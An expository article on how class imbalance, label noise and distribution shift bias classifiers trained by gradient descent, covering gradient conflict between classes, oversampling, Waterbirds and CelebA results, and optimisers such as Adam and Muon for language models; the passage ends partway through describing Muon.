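# How imbalanced, noisy and shifted data bias models trained by gradient descent

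## What training minimises, and how data can mislead it

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually build one by collecting labelled examples, choosing a measure of error, and running an algorithm that adjusts the function's parameters until its average error on those examples is small. Much of modern machine learning works this way, but a model with a very low average error can still get nearly every member of a rare class wrong, fail on a small group of people, or break down on inputs unlike its training data. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on class imbalance has documented the problem since the 1990s. Researchers have developed remedies faster than they have explained the problem.

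### The loss, the average and the gradient

A worked case in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, sorts small images into cats, chickens and dogs. The classifier gives each class $j$ a raw score, the logit:

$$o_j = \mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{x} + b_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of pixel values, $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds one weight per pixel for class $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. A neural network puts many layers of computation in front of this formula but usually ends with it. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

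$$\hat y_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog.

The cross-entropy loss measures how bad that prediction is. It is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class $y$, so $\ell = -\log \hat y_y$. The loss is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Training uses this loss instead of a count of mistakes because a small change to the parameters almost always leaves the count the same, which gives the algorithm no direction to move in.

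Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters, $n$ for the number of training examples, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on the $i$-th example. The engineer cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss over the data the model will encounter in use. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average training loss can stand in for the true risk only when the training data come from the same distribution as the data in use and there are enough of them. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average loss. Each example has weight $1/n$, so a group that makes up 1%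 of the data gets 1% of the weight in the objective.

Gradient descent does the minimising. It starts from some initial parameters and repeats one step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step moves in the opposite direction. In practice, each step usually averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the label, which is $(0.21, -0.31, 0.10)$ for the chicken image. One step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave it.

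Suppose a blurry photo has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt. The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly 0.6 and 0.4. A model that reaches this minimum therefore outputs the true probabilities of the training distribution, whatever that distribution is.

### Noise, imbalance and shift

Label noise means that some training examples have wrong labels. Mild random noise need not change the predicted class if the model treats similar pictures alike. For example, if annotators mislabel one in ten pictures of some kind at random, the property above implies that the best prediction for that kind is 0.9 on the right class and 0.1 on the wrong one, so the right class still gets the highest probability. But an overparameterised model has enough capacity to fit every training example separately, including those with wrong labels. MIT's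 *Data-Centric AI vs Model-Centric AI*, a set of lecture slides, cites a 2017 result by Zhang and colleagues that deep networks easily fit randomly assigned labels.

Class imbalance means that some labels have far more examples than others. Fraud might make up 0.2% of card transactions, to take a case from MIT's *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*, and a program that always answers "not fraud" would then be right 99.8% of the time. The arithmetic is easiest at an imbalance ratio of 99 to 1. Take 1,000 examples, 990 from the majority class and 10 from the minority, and a classifier that always answers with the majority class. Its accuracy is 990/1,000, or 99%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class instead, with every class counting equally:

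$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{prediction} = k \mid \text{label} = k)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The same classifier gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so it scores 50%, no better than a coin.

The training loss can be nearly as misleading as accuracy. When 99% of examples belong to one class, a model that ignores its input and gives each class a probability of one half has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. If it instead gives the common class 0.99 and the rare class 0.01, the loss falls by more than 90%, to 0.056, even though the model still ignores its input.

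Data can be imbalanced even when the labels are balanced. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of classes with equal numbers of images in which one type of scanner or one camera viewpoint is rare. Balanced accuracy does not detect this kind of imbalance. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, does, but someone must first decide what the groups are.

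Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on, $p_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. If the difference is unrestricted, no method can correct for it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of the labels "cat" and "dog" swapping overnight while the pictures stay the same, a change that the pictures alone would not reveal. Useful theory therefore starts with an assumption about what stays fixed.

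- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, $p(x)$, and leaves the relation of label to input, $p(y \mid x)$, alone. A driving system trained in sunny San Francisco goes to work in snowy Boston, where a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- **Label shift** changes how common each class is, $p(y)$, while each class looks the same as before, so $p(x \mid y)$ is fixed. A spam filter trained on mail that is half spam meets an inbox that is 90% spam.
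- **Concept shift** changes $p(y \mid x)$ itself. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States.
- **Subpopulation shift** changes the proportions of groups. A speech recogniser trained mostly on native speakers, with a few others mixed in, meets a public in which the others are common.

These categories overlap. If the training distribution is a mixture of groups, $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, the distribution in use may contain the same groups $P_g$ in new proportions, $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$. This is label shift when the groups are the classes. Papers also use the terms differently. Tamang and colleagues count a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier as a shift in meaning, although the definition of "cat" has not changed. An input like the fox, drawn from a different distribution than the training data, is called out-of-distribution.

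### Waterbirds and CelebA

Research on minority groups often uses two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. The bird itself is the core feature. CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists all the group sizes.

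| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

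A classifier that looked only at the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training set correctly but get every example in two of the four groups wrong. The correlation in CelebA is more lopsided. Dark-haired people divide almost evenly between men and women, but only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that labels every man dark-haired is therefore right about 98% of the men but wrong about every blond one. This is the same problem as in the 99-to-1 example, but among the men only.

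Both datasets thus mix several troubles. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate them with Bayes' rule. They treat an input as a core part $x_{\text{core}}$ plus an attribute $a$, such as the background, and split the model's prediction into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

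They assume that the core factor stays the same from training to use. The middle factor goes wrong when an attribute accompanies one label only in training (a spurious correlation), when a value of the attribute is rare, or when that value never occurs in training. The last factor goes wrong under class imbalance. They identify a spurious correlation and class imbalance in CelebA, and both of these plus a rare attribute in Waterbirds. Waterbirds also has some label noise, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version with corrected labels.

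Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on each dataset by ERM. Its test accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, compared with 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group. The Waterbirds test set spreads each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds, so the average here weights the groups by their training proportions. This weighting affects any comparison with other papers. The validation set has the same even spread, which makes tuning for the worst group easier than it would be in most real projects.

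### Where the bias comes from

Part of the bias can arise with no failure of learning at all. A model that minimises cross-entropy perfectly reports the probabilities of its training distribution, and those include the class frequencies. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, work this out for two bell-shaped classes of equal spread whose centres lie $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. With an imbalance ratio of $\rho$, the best possible boundary moves towards the minority class by an amount proportional to $\log \rho$. Setting aside their adjustment for the number of dimensions, the ideal classifier's error on the minority class is

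$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\log \rho}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $\Delta = 3$. With balanced classes the error is 6.7%. At 99 to 1 it is 51%, while the overall accuracy is 99.4%. So a flawless estimate misses half the minority.

Whether to call that a bias depends on how the classifier is used. If the class frequencies in use match those in training and all mistakes are equally serious, this classifier is the right one. Otherwise, or if the goal is balanced accuracy, it can be corrected after training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit. In the example, this brings the minority error back down to 6.7% but raises the majority error to the same figure, so overall accuracy falls from 99.4% to 93.3%. Real networks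 often give poorly calibrated probabilities, so Menon and colleagues also tune the size of the subtraction.

Imbalance can also bias a model that has not finished converging. Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on a two-class image task using only the majority examples, then switched to the full loss, in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. Gradient descent needed a further 469 epochs (passes through the training set) on average to settle, though the parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall size. The two solutions are close together and the gradient between them is tiny, so a training run that stops early can easily stop at the majority-only solution. The Waterbirds results fit this picture, though they do not isolate the cause. After one epoch of ERM, test accuracy was already 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on the worst group, which took the full 300 epochs to reach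 60.0%. Training for longer helps here, and a different update rule can also help. In the idealised models of Lezane and colleagues, the bounds on the time to leave the majority-dominated phase worsen less with imbalance under several alternative rules than under plain gradient descent.

The network eventually fitted the whole training set, so slow progress cannot explain the 40% error that remained in the worst group. An overparameterised model has many solutions with zero training error, and the training loss cannot rank them. The algorithm's implicit bias determines which one it reaches. The simplest case is a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Scaling up the weights brings the loss ever closer to zero without moving the boundary, so the loss has no minimum. Gradient descent on cross-entropy still gradually moves towards the boundary with the largest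 margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) builds its account of rare classes on this result. For minority groups, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that large models favour solutions that memorise few examples. One such solution is to classify by background and memorise the 240 Waterbirds exceptions.

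The remedy at this point is to change which solution training reaches, by discarding part of the majority, regularising strongly alongside an objective that protects the worst group, or using a smaller model with extra weight on the minority. Menon's subtraction would not help. On Waterbirds it raises the waterbird logit relative to the landbird logit by about 1.2 for every image, whatever the background, so the model's dependence on the background stays the same.

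## How frequent classes dominate the early gradient

The loss that training minimises is an average over examples, so its gradient is a sum with one part for each class. With a majority and a minority class,

$$\nabla L = g_{\text{maj}} + g_{\text{min}}, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } k} \nabla \ell_i$$

Both parts have the same divisor $n$. If the examples of the two classes are about equally hard, a class with 60 times as many examples therefore contributes a vector about 60 times as long. The model has only one set of parameters and takes one step for both classes. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the minority's part of the loss by approximately

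$$\Delta L_{\text{min}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{min}} \cdot (g_{\text{min}} + g_{\text{maj}}) = -\eta\, \|g_{\text{min}}\|^2 \,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients and $C = \|g_{\text{maj}}\| / \|g_{\text{min}}\|$. The minority loss falls only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$$

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) derive this condition in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* and apply it to each class, where $C$ is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of its own. If $C = 1$, the condition holds at any angle between the gradients short of 180 degrees. If $C = 60$ for the minority class, the cosine of the angle must stay above $-1/60$, so the gradients can be at most about 91 degrees apart. For the majority class, $C$ is then $1/60$, and the condition holds at every angle.

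Suppose the majority and minority gradients lie 120 degrees apart at $C = 60$. One step then lowers the majority's part of the loss by 3,570 and raises the minority's part by 29, in units of $\eta\|g_{\text{min}}\|^2$. The total loss falls by 3,541, so the training curve looks good, but per example the minority loss rises about half as fast as the majority loss falls.

Angles this wide are normal at the start of training. A linear classifier with all weights at zero gives every image a probability of one half for each class. Its first gradient step therefore adds the majority images to the weights and subtracts the minority images, all scaled by the same factor. This makes the cosine between the two class gradients equal to minus the cosine between the two average images. Because pixel brightness is never negative, the average photographs of a truck and a car are similar vectors, and the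 gradients point in nearly opposite directions. For both classes' losses to fall at an imbalance of 60 to 1, the average images would have to be almost at right angles.

With more than two classes, $C$ compares one class's gradient with the sum of all the others. $C$ is largest when all the others point the same way. In that case, ten balanced classes give $C = 9$, so some conflict exists even without imbalance. If the class sizes fall from 5,000 to 50, as in one of Francazi's datasets, $C$ for the rarest class can reach about 246.

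Francazi and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for gradient descent. It assumes that each class's loss has a bounded gradient that changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the angle condition holds at every step. Then the gradient of each class's loss becomes small at some point in training, though this can also happen at a poor solution. The theorem also requires small steps. When the gradients are at right angles, the largest step it allows is 1,800 times smaller at $C = 60$ than at $C = 1$. It does not cover dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or activation functions with a kink, such as the common ReLU, although the experiments include both. Francazi and colleagues also give a simple quadratic loss for which a class's loss cannot fall unless the angle condition holds, so plain gradient descent cannot guarantee steady progress on every class even for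 convex problems.

### The initial drop in minority recall

Francazi and colleagues tracked recall, the accuracy on a single class, while training a small convolutional network to tell animals from vehicles. They merged the classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into 30,000 images of animals and 500 of vehicles. Each training step used the full dataset, so one step was one epoch. Within the first epoch, recall rose to 1 on animals and fell to 0 on vehicles. After about 200 epochs, the network had still not begun to learn vehicles. It took about 2,200 epochs to reach a balanced accuracy of 70% on a test set with equal numbers of both.

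Some of the early preference for one class can come from the network itself. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) found that a network can favour particular predictions before it has seen any data. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, describe large untrained networks that give a few classes high probability and the rest almost none. So a single run could, by chance, start with minority recall near zero. But this initial bias cannot be the main cause of the drop in the animals-and-vehicles test, because the drop disappeared when Francazi and colleagues changed only the update rule.

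The drop also appears in data other than photographs. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. Majority recall reached at least 99% within three epochs. On most datasets, the minority loss first rose and minority recall on the training set fell to 0, but recall later rose to about 100%. On three balanced datasets, the networks learned both classes at the same pace.

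One exception was a dataset with an imbalance ratio of 110 but almost no overlap between its classes, where the network learned both equally fast. This fits the angle condition, since classes with little in common should produce gradients that conflict less, and a majority that is easy to fit soon stops producing a large gradient. The number of minority examples matters as well as the ratio. In another dataset, with a ratio of 111 but more than 1,290 minority examples, the minority class lagged without dropping to zero. A third, with a ratio of 36 but only 7 minority examples, did show the drop.

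A network can learn to distinguish common classes from each other first, then common classes from rare ones, and finally rare classes from each other. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. When they weighted each example by the inverse of its class frequency, the network learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

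The length of the delay depends on how quickly the majority gradient shrinks. Francazi and colleagues argue that this gradient must fall by a factor of about the imbalance ratio before the minority's signal has much effect, so they expect the time to learn the minority to grow in proportion to that ratio. Their results are roughly consistent with this. The same small network needed 272 steps to reach 70% balanced accuracy on trucks and cars with a 7 to 1 imbalance, and about eight times as many on animals and vehicles at 60 to 1. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ and each had its own tuned learning rate.

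This makes it harder to choose settings before the final training run. Engineers usually choose learning rates and other settings by comparing many short runs. On the 60-to-1 task, recall on vehicles would be near zero in every run of a few hundred steps, so it wouldn't help them identify the better settings.

The cause is the gap between the lengths of the classes' gradients, which class counts only approximate. A class can also have a large gradient because it is hard to learn. Once the model fits the majority, $C$ no longer matches the class counts, so a weight that was right at the first step can be wrong later. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and Baratin (2024) find a similar shift for groups within the data. They solve the training dynamics of a linear classifier on a mixture of groups and show that the group it favours can change during training, because different properties of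 the groups matter at different times.

### Giving each class a gradient of equal length

If the problem is that one gradient is too long, a natural fix is to make both the same length. Per-class normalised gradient descent divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \left( \frac{g_{\text{maj}}}{\|g_{\text{maj}}\|} + \frac{g_{\text{min}}}{\|g_{\text{min}}\|} \right)$$

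To first order, a step now lowers each class's loss by $\eta\,(1 + \cos\alpha)$ times the length of that class's gradient. This amount is positive for every angle $\alpha$ below 180 degrees, whatever the imbalance, so with a small enough learning rate both losses fall from the first step. Under the same smoothness assumptions as before, Francazi and colleagues prove that each class's gradient becomes small at some point in training, provided the two gradients never point in exactly opposite directions.

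That proviso eventually fails when classes overlap, because training reaches a point where lowering one class's loss any further raises the other's, and the two gradients point in opposite directions. The normalised update is then zero, even if one class still has a large loss. There can be many such points, and where the method stops depends on where it started. A stronger theorem shows that both losses reach their global minimum, but it assumes that a class's gradient is zero only where that class's loss is already at its minimum. Its conclusion also implies that one set of parameters can minimise both losses at once, which is plausible for an overparameterised model on its training set but false for a small model on overlapping classes.

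On animals and vehicles, normalised descent reached 70% balanced accuracy in 122 steps, while ordinary gradient descent took about 2,200. Its best test result over 3,500 steps was 87.6%, against 73.3% for ordinary gradient descent. Part of the difference may come from where the two methods can stop. Ordinary gradient descent stops when the two class gradients cancel. If those gradients are not zero, the mean gradient over minority examples must be about 60 times as large as the mean over majority examples. Normalised descent does not favour solutions that fit the majority better in this way. But on a harder task with 100 classes, normalisation raised balanced accuracy only from 13.5% to 14.4%.

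### Why small batches bring the drop back

Most training computes each step from a small random batch. In this setting, Francazi and colleagues found that the drop in performance on minority classes returned in full even when they normalised each class's gradient within every batch.

The reason is that normalising corrects a vector's length and leaves its direction alone. A batch with $\tilde n_k$ examples of class $k$ gives the true class gradient plus random noise that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\tilde n_k}$. After normalisation, the part of the step that still points along the class's true gradient $\bar g_k$, here averaged over the class, is approximately

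$$1 - \frac{\|Z_k\|^2 \sin^2\theta_k}{2\,\tilde n_k\, \|\bar g_k\|^2}$$

where $Z_k$ is the noise of a single example and $\theta_k$ is the angle between that noise and the true gradient. Take a batch with 120 majority and 2 minority examples, and suppose the noise is as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it. The majority keeps 99.6% of its useful signal and the minority keeps 75%. The loss of signal is 60 times as large for the minority, which is the imbalance ratio again. Real single-example noise can be much larger than the gradient, and then most of the minority's step is noise.

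The theorem for batches also assumes that this noise has bounded variance, and its guarantee is weaker. Each class's gradient is guaranteed to shrink only to a level set by the noise, and the class losses are guaranteed to fall steadily on average only if the batches are large.

Francazi and colleagues tested this explanation by computing how much signal each class was losing and scaling up its gradient to compensate. The drop disappeared, and minority recall rose from the start. This shows that normalisation had left noise in the direction of the gradient uncorrected. The correction takes too much computation for ordinary use because it needs the gradient over the full dataset every few steps. It also amplifies the minority's noise along with its signal.

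The same noise probably explains why the number of minority examples mattered in the 30 datasets of Mustapha and colleagues. Each batch held between 1/32 and 1/100 of the data, so most batches contained no minority examples when the dataset had only 7, while a typical batch contained ten or more when the dataset had more than 1,000.

### Oversampling

Oversampling means showing minority examples to the model more often than they occur in the data. In the version Francazi and colleagues used, every batch contains equal numbers from each class, so at 60 to 1 the model sees each vehicle about 60 times in one pass over the animals. The equal numbers bring the lengths of the two gradients closer together and remove the minority's extra noise. This addresses both causes of the drop, which did not occur in any of their oversampled runs.

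These are their results on animals and vehicles:

| Method | Steps to 70% balanced accuracy | Best balanced accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the full dataset | 2,200 | 73.3% |
| The same, normalised per class | 122 | 87.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1,540 | 81% |
| The same, with oversampling | 11 | 89.3% |
| The same, with oversampling and normalisation | 5 | 94.2% |

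Each step in the first two rows uses all 30,500 images, so it takes far more computation than a step in the other rows. Adding normalisation to oversampling helped here, but on the 100-class task oversampling alone reached 39.2%, against 38.0% for the combination.

*Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) points out that reweighting the minority's loss is equivalent to oversampling, which copies the minority's examples and trains on the enlarged dataset. The equivalence is exact for full-dataset gradients. With small batches, the expected steps still point the same way, but the reweighted step is much noisier. In a random batch of 122 at 60 to 1, reweighting takes about two vehicles and multiplies their noisy gradient by 60, while oversampling averages over 61 vehicles. Francazi and colleagues cite earlier work in which resampling often beat reweighting by a wide margin.

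Neither method adds information about the minority. If one of the 500 vehicles carries a wrong label, that mistake now counts 60 times per pass, and *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* warns that both methods can overfit such noise. When Mustapha and colleagues oversampled their 30 datasets, minority recall on test data generally improved, but mostly with worse results on the majority, and minority recall stayed low on many of the most imbalanced datasets. Some of the 30 have only a handful of minority examples, and repeating those balances the gradient but provides little information about the rest of the class.

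### The majority-only solution

Francazi's analysis tracks how the loss of each class changes from step to step, while Bachoc and colleagues study where training moves the parameters. They split the loss as $L = L_1 + L_0$, where $L_1$ comes from the majority and $L_0$ from the minority. The minority can be any small group, including one that nobody has labelled. They call a point a majority-only solution if the gradient of $L_1$ is zero there, and a full solution if the gradient of $L$ is zero.

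Their main theorem pairs these points. Let $\tau$ bound the gradient and the curvature of the minority loss, and let $\delta$ be the least curvature the majority loss may have, in any direction, wherever its gradient is small. If $\tau$ is small enough, each majority-only solution has exactly one full solution near it, at a distance of at most

$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

The theorem requires $\tau$ to be below both $\delta/8$ and $\delta^2/(32M)$, where $M$ bounds how fast the curvature changes. With $\delta = M = 1$, for example, $\tau$ must be below 1/32, and the two solutions then lie less than 1/8 apart. In linear regression, the bound on the gap depends on the ratio of the group sizes and on how much each group varies, so a small group with little internal variation is the easiest to miss.

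The geometry also explains why early training looks like training on the majority alone. A step on the full loss lowers the majority loss unless the minority gradient is at least as long as the majority gradient. This is Francazi's condition again, applied to the majority. Under the theorem's assumptions, the exception can occur only within $2\tau/\delta$ of a majority-only solution or another point where the majority gradient vanishes. In these small regions, the minority loss falls wherever the majority loss stops falling.

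Outside those regions, the minority loss does not always rise, since both losses may fall together. In a separate result for linear regression, Bachoc and colleagues prove that a step on the full loss never helps the minority within a certain ball of parameter values. The ball's radius grows with the distance between the full solution and the solution that fits the minority alone.

The assumptions rule out many modern networks. The theorem requires two continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. More seriously, it requires the majority loss to curve in every direction near its solutions. The parameters of an overparameterised network can usually move in some directions without changing any majority prediction, so the loss has zero curvature in those directions. Bachoc and colleagues appeal to regularisation, which penalises large weights and can add some curvature. But a weak penalty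 gives a small $\delta$, and $\tau$ then has to be smaller still. Their main image experiments illustrate the behaviour the theorem describes, but they used no such penalty and so fall outside its conditions.

### How long catching up takes

Bachoc and colleagues derive their time bounds for continuous training, the limit of very small steps. If $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the full loss, the gradient at a point is at most $\Lambda$ times the distance to the solution. The distance can therefore shrink no faster than $e^{-\Lambda t}$. Suppose training happens to pass exactly through a majority-only solution. To cut the remaining distance to the full solution to a fraction $\epsilon$, it then needs an extra time of at least

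$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

With $\Lambda = 1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the formula gives a catch-up phase of about 460 steps, regardless of the imbalance. The bound on the time needed to first reach the majority-only solution does grow with imbalance, because that solution moves closer to the full one. In a one-parameter example, this first phase lasts about 525 steps when the minority has 1% of the majority's weight and 990 steps when it has 0.01%, while the catch-up phase stays near 460 steps in both cases.

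This is compatible with Francazi's expectation that the time to learn the minority grows in proportion to the imbalance ratio, because the two results concern different situations. If only the minority uses a feature, the majority loss is flat in that feature's direction, so all the curvature comes from the minority loss and is proportional to the minority's share of the data. Gradient descent along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$, so halving the minority's share doubles the time. Bachoc's pairing theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the majority loss to curve at least eight times as strongly as the minority loss in every direction. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on learning time, so it permits slower learning.

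The 469-epoch result from the previous section comes from a test of catch-up time by Bachoc and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, to tell trucks from cars. Starting from the majority-only solution, they counted the epochs until a further step closed less than 1% of the remaining distance to the full solution. Over 30 runs, the count had a standard deviation of only 9 epochs.

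That starting point was deliberately bad. In a companion test on the same task, a network that started at the majority-only solution took 600 epochs to reach 99% training accuracy on the minority, while one with an ordinary random start took 140. The randomly started network reached 99% overall accuracy after 100 epochs, when its minority loss was still much higher than at epoch 140. A typical run therefore needed about 40% more training to reach 99% on the minority than to reach 99% overall, and the 469 epochs are closer to a worst case.

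The delay can be far longer on other tasks. Bachoc and colleagues cut one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a fraction of its 5,000 images. They measured, as a percentage, how many more epochs that class needed than the whole dataset to reach 90% training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | 1% of images kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
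| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 152% | 112% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157% | 86% | 68% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

With 1% of the images kept, ResNet-18 needed almost four times as many epochs to learn the rare class as to learn the dataset as a whole. Its accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. The largest networks had the shortest relative delays. Size is probably not the only reason, since VGG19 and ResNet-50 are similar in size but their relative delays differ widely. The delay also remained when Bachoc and colleagues switched to AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser.

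### When longer training is enough

All these delays are in training-set accuracy. Longer training alone is enough to raise accuracy on new minority examples when the model has not yet fitted the minority class and its training examples represent the rest of the class well. In the CIFAR-10 tests, both conditions held to a useful degree, and minority accuracy on test images also caught up late in training.

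A census dataset gives the opposite result. Bachoc and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict whether a person has a high income. XGBoost adds small decision trees one after another instead of adjusting a fixed set of parameters by gradient descent. High-income women made up about 3% of the training data. As they added trees, training accuracy on this group rose from 55% to 85%. Test accuracy on the group rose from 53% to 60% by the second measurement and then stayed there, so nearly all the extra training went into memorising the women in the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.8%.

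Mustapha and colleagues found the same gap in most of their 30 datasets, where networks with perfect minority recall in training still did worse on minority test examples than on majority ones. The early drop may contribute to this. Francazi and colleagues cite an argument by Ye and colleagues (2021) that a network that fits the majority first and the minority later tends to overfit the minority. If so, oversampling from the first step is better than waiting, even when training time is not limited.

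An engineer can tell the cases apart by tracking minority accuracy on both training and held-out data. If both are still rising, more epochs will help. If training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy stays flat, the model needs more minority data or a different solution instead. The held-out set must contain enough minority examples to measure the change. With 30 examples and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement in the census test.

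## Rare words, rare groups and the choice of optimiser

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so every token in its vocabulary is a class. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 50,608 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up 8.8% of the text and the top ten would make up 26%. Each token beyond the first thousand would account for less than 0.01%, but together these tokens would make up 34%.

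Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call this pattern heavy-tailed class imbalance in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. Rare classes affect the average loss more here than in a two-class problem split 99 to 1, where a model that never learns the minority class fails on only 1% of the data. A language model that learns only the thousand most common tokens fails on a third of its data, so slow progress on rare classes keeps the average loss high. Kunstner and colleagues offer this as a main reason why language models train much faster with Adam than with gradient descent, while image networks often train about equally well with either.

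### Four update rules

An optimiser is a rule for turning the gradient into a change in the parameters. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta g$, the learning rate times the gradient, so a parameter whose gradient is a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less.

Sign descent discards the size of each entry and keeps only its sign:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\text{sign}(g)$$

Every parameter with a non-zero gradient now moves by exactly $\eta$.

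Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and a tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The usual version corrects both averages for starting at zero. If a parameter's gradient stays constant, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is close to 1 or $-1$, and Adam takes nearly the same step as sign descent. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ shrinks while $v$ does not, so the step gets smaller. Theorists often switch off the averaging, which reduces Adam to sign descent.

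Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, set out its steps:

1. Add the new gradient matrix to a decaying sum of earlier ones, $B \leftarrow \mu B + G$.
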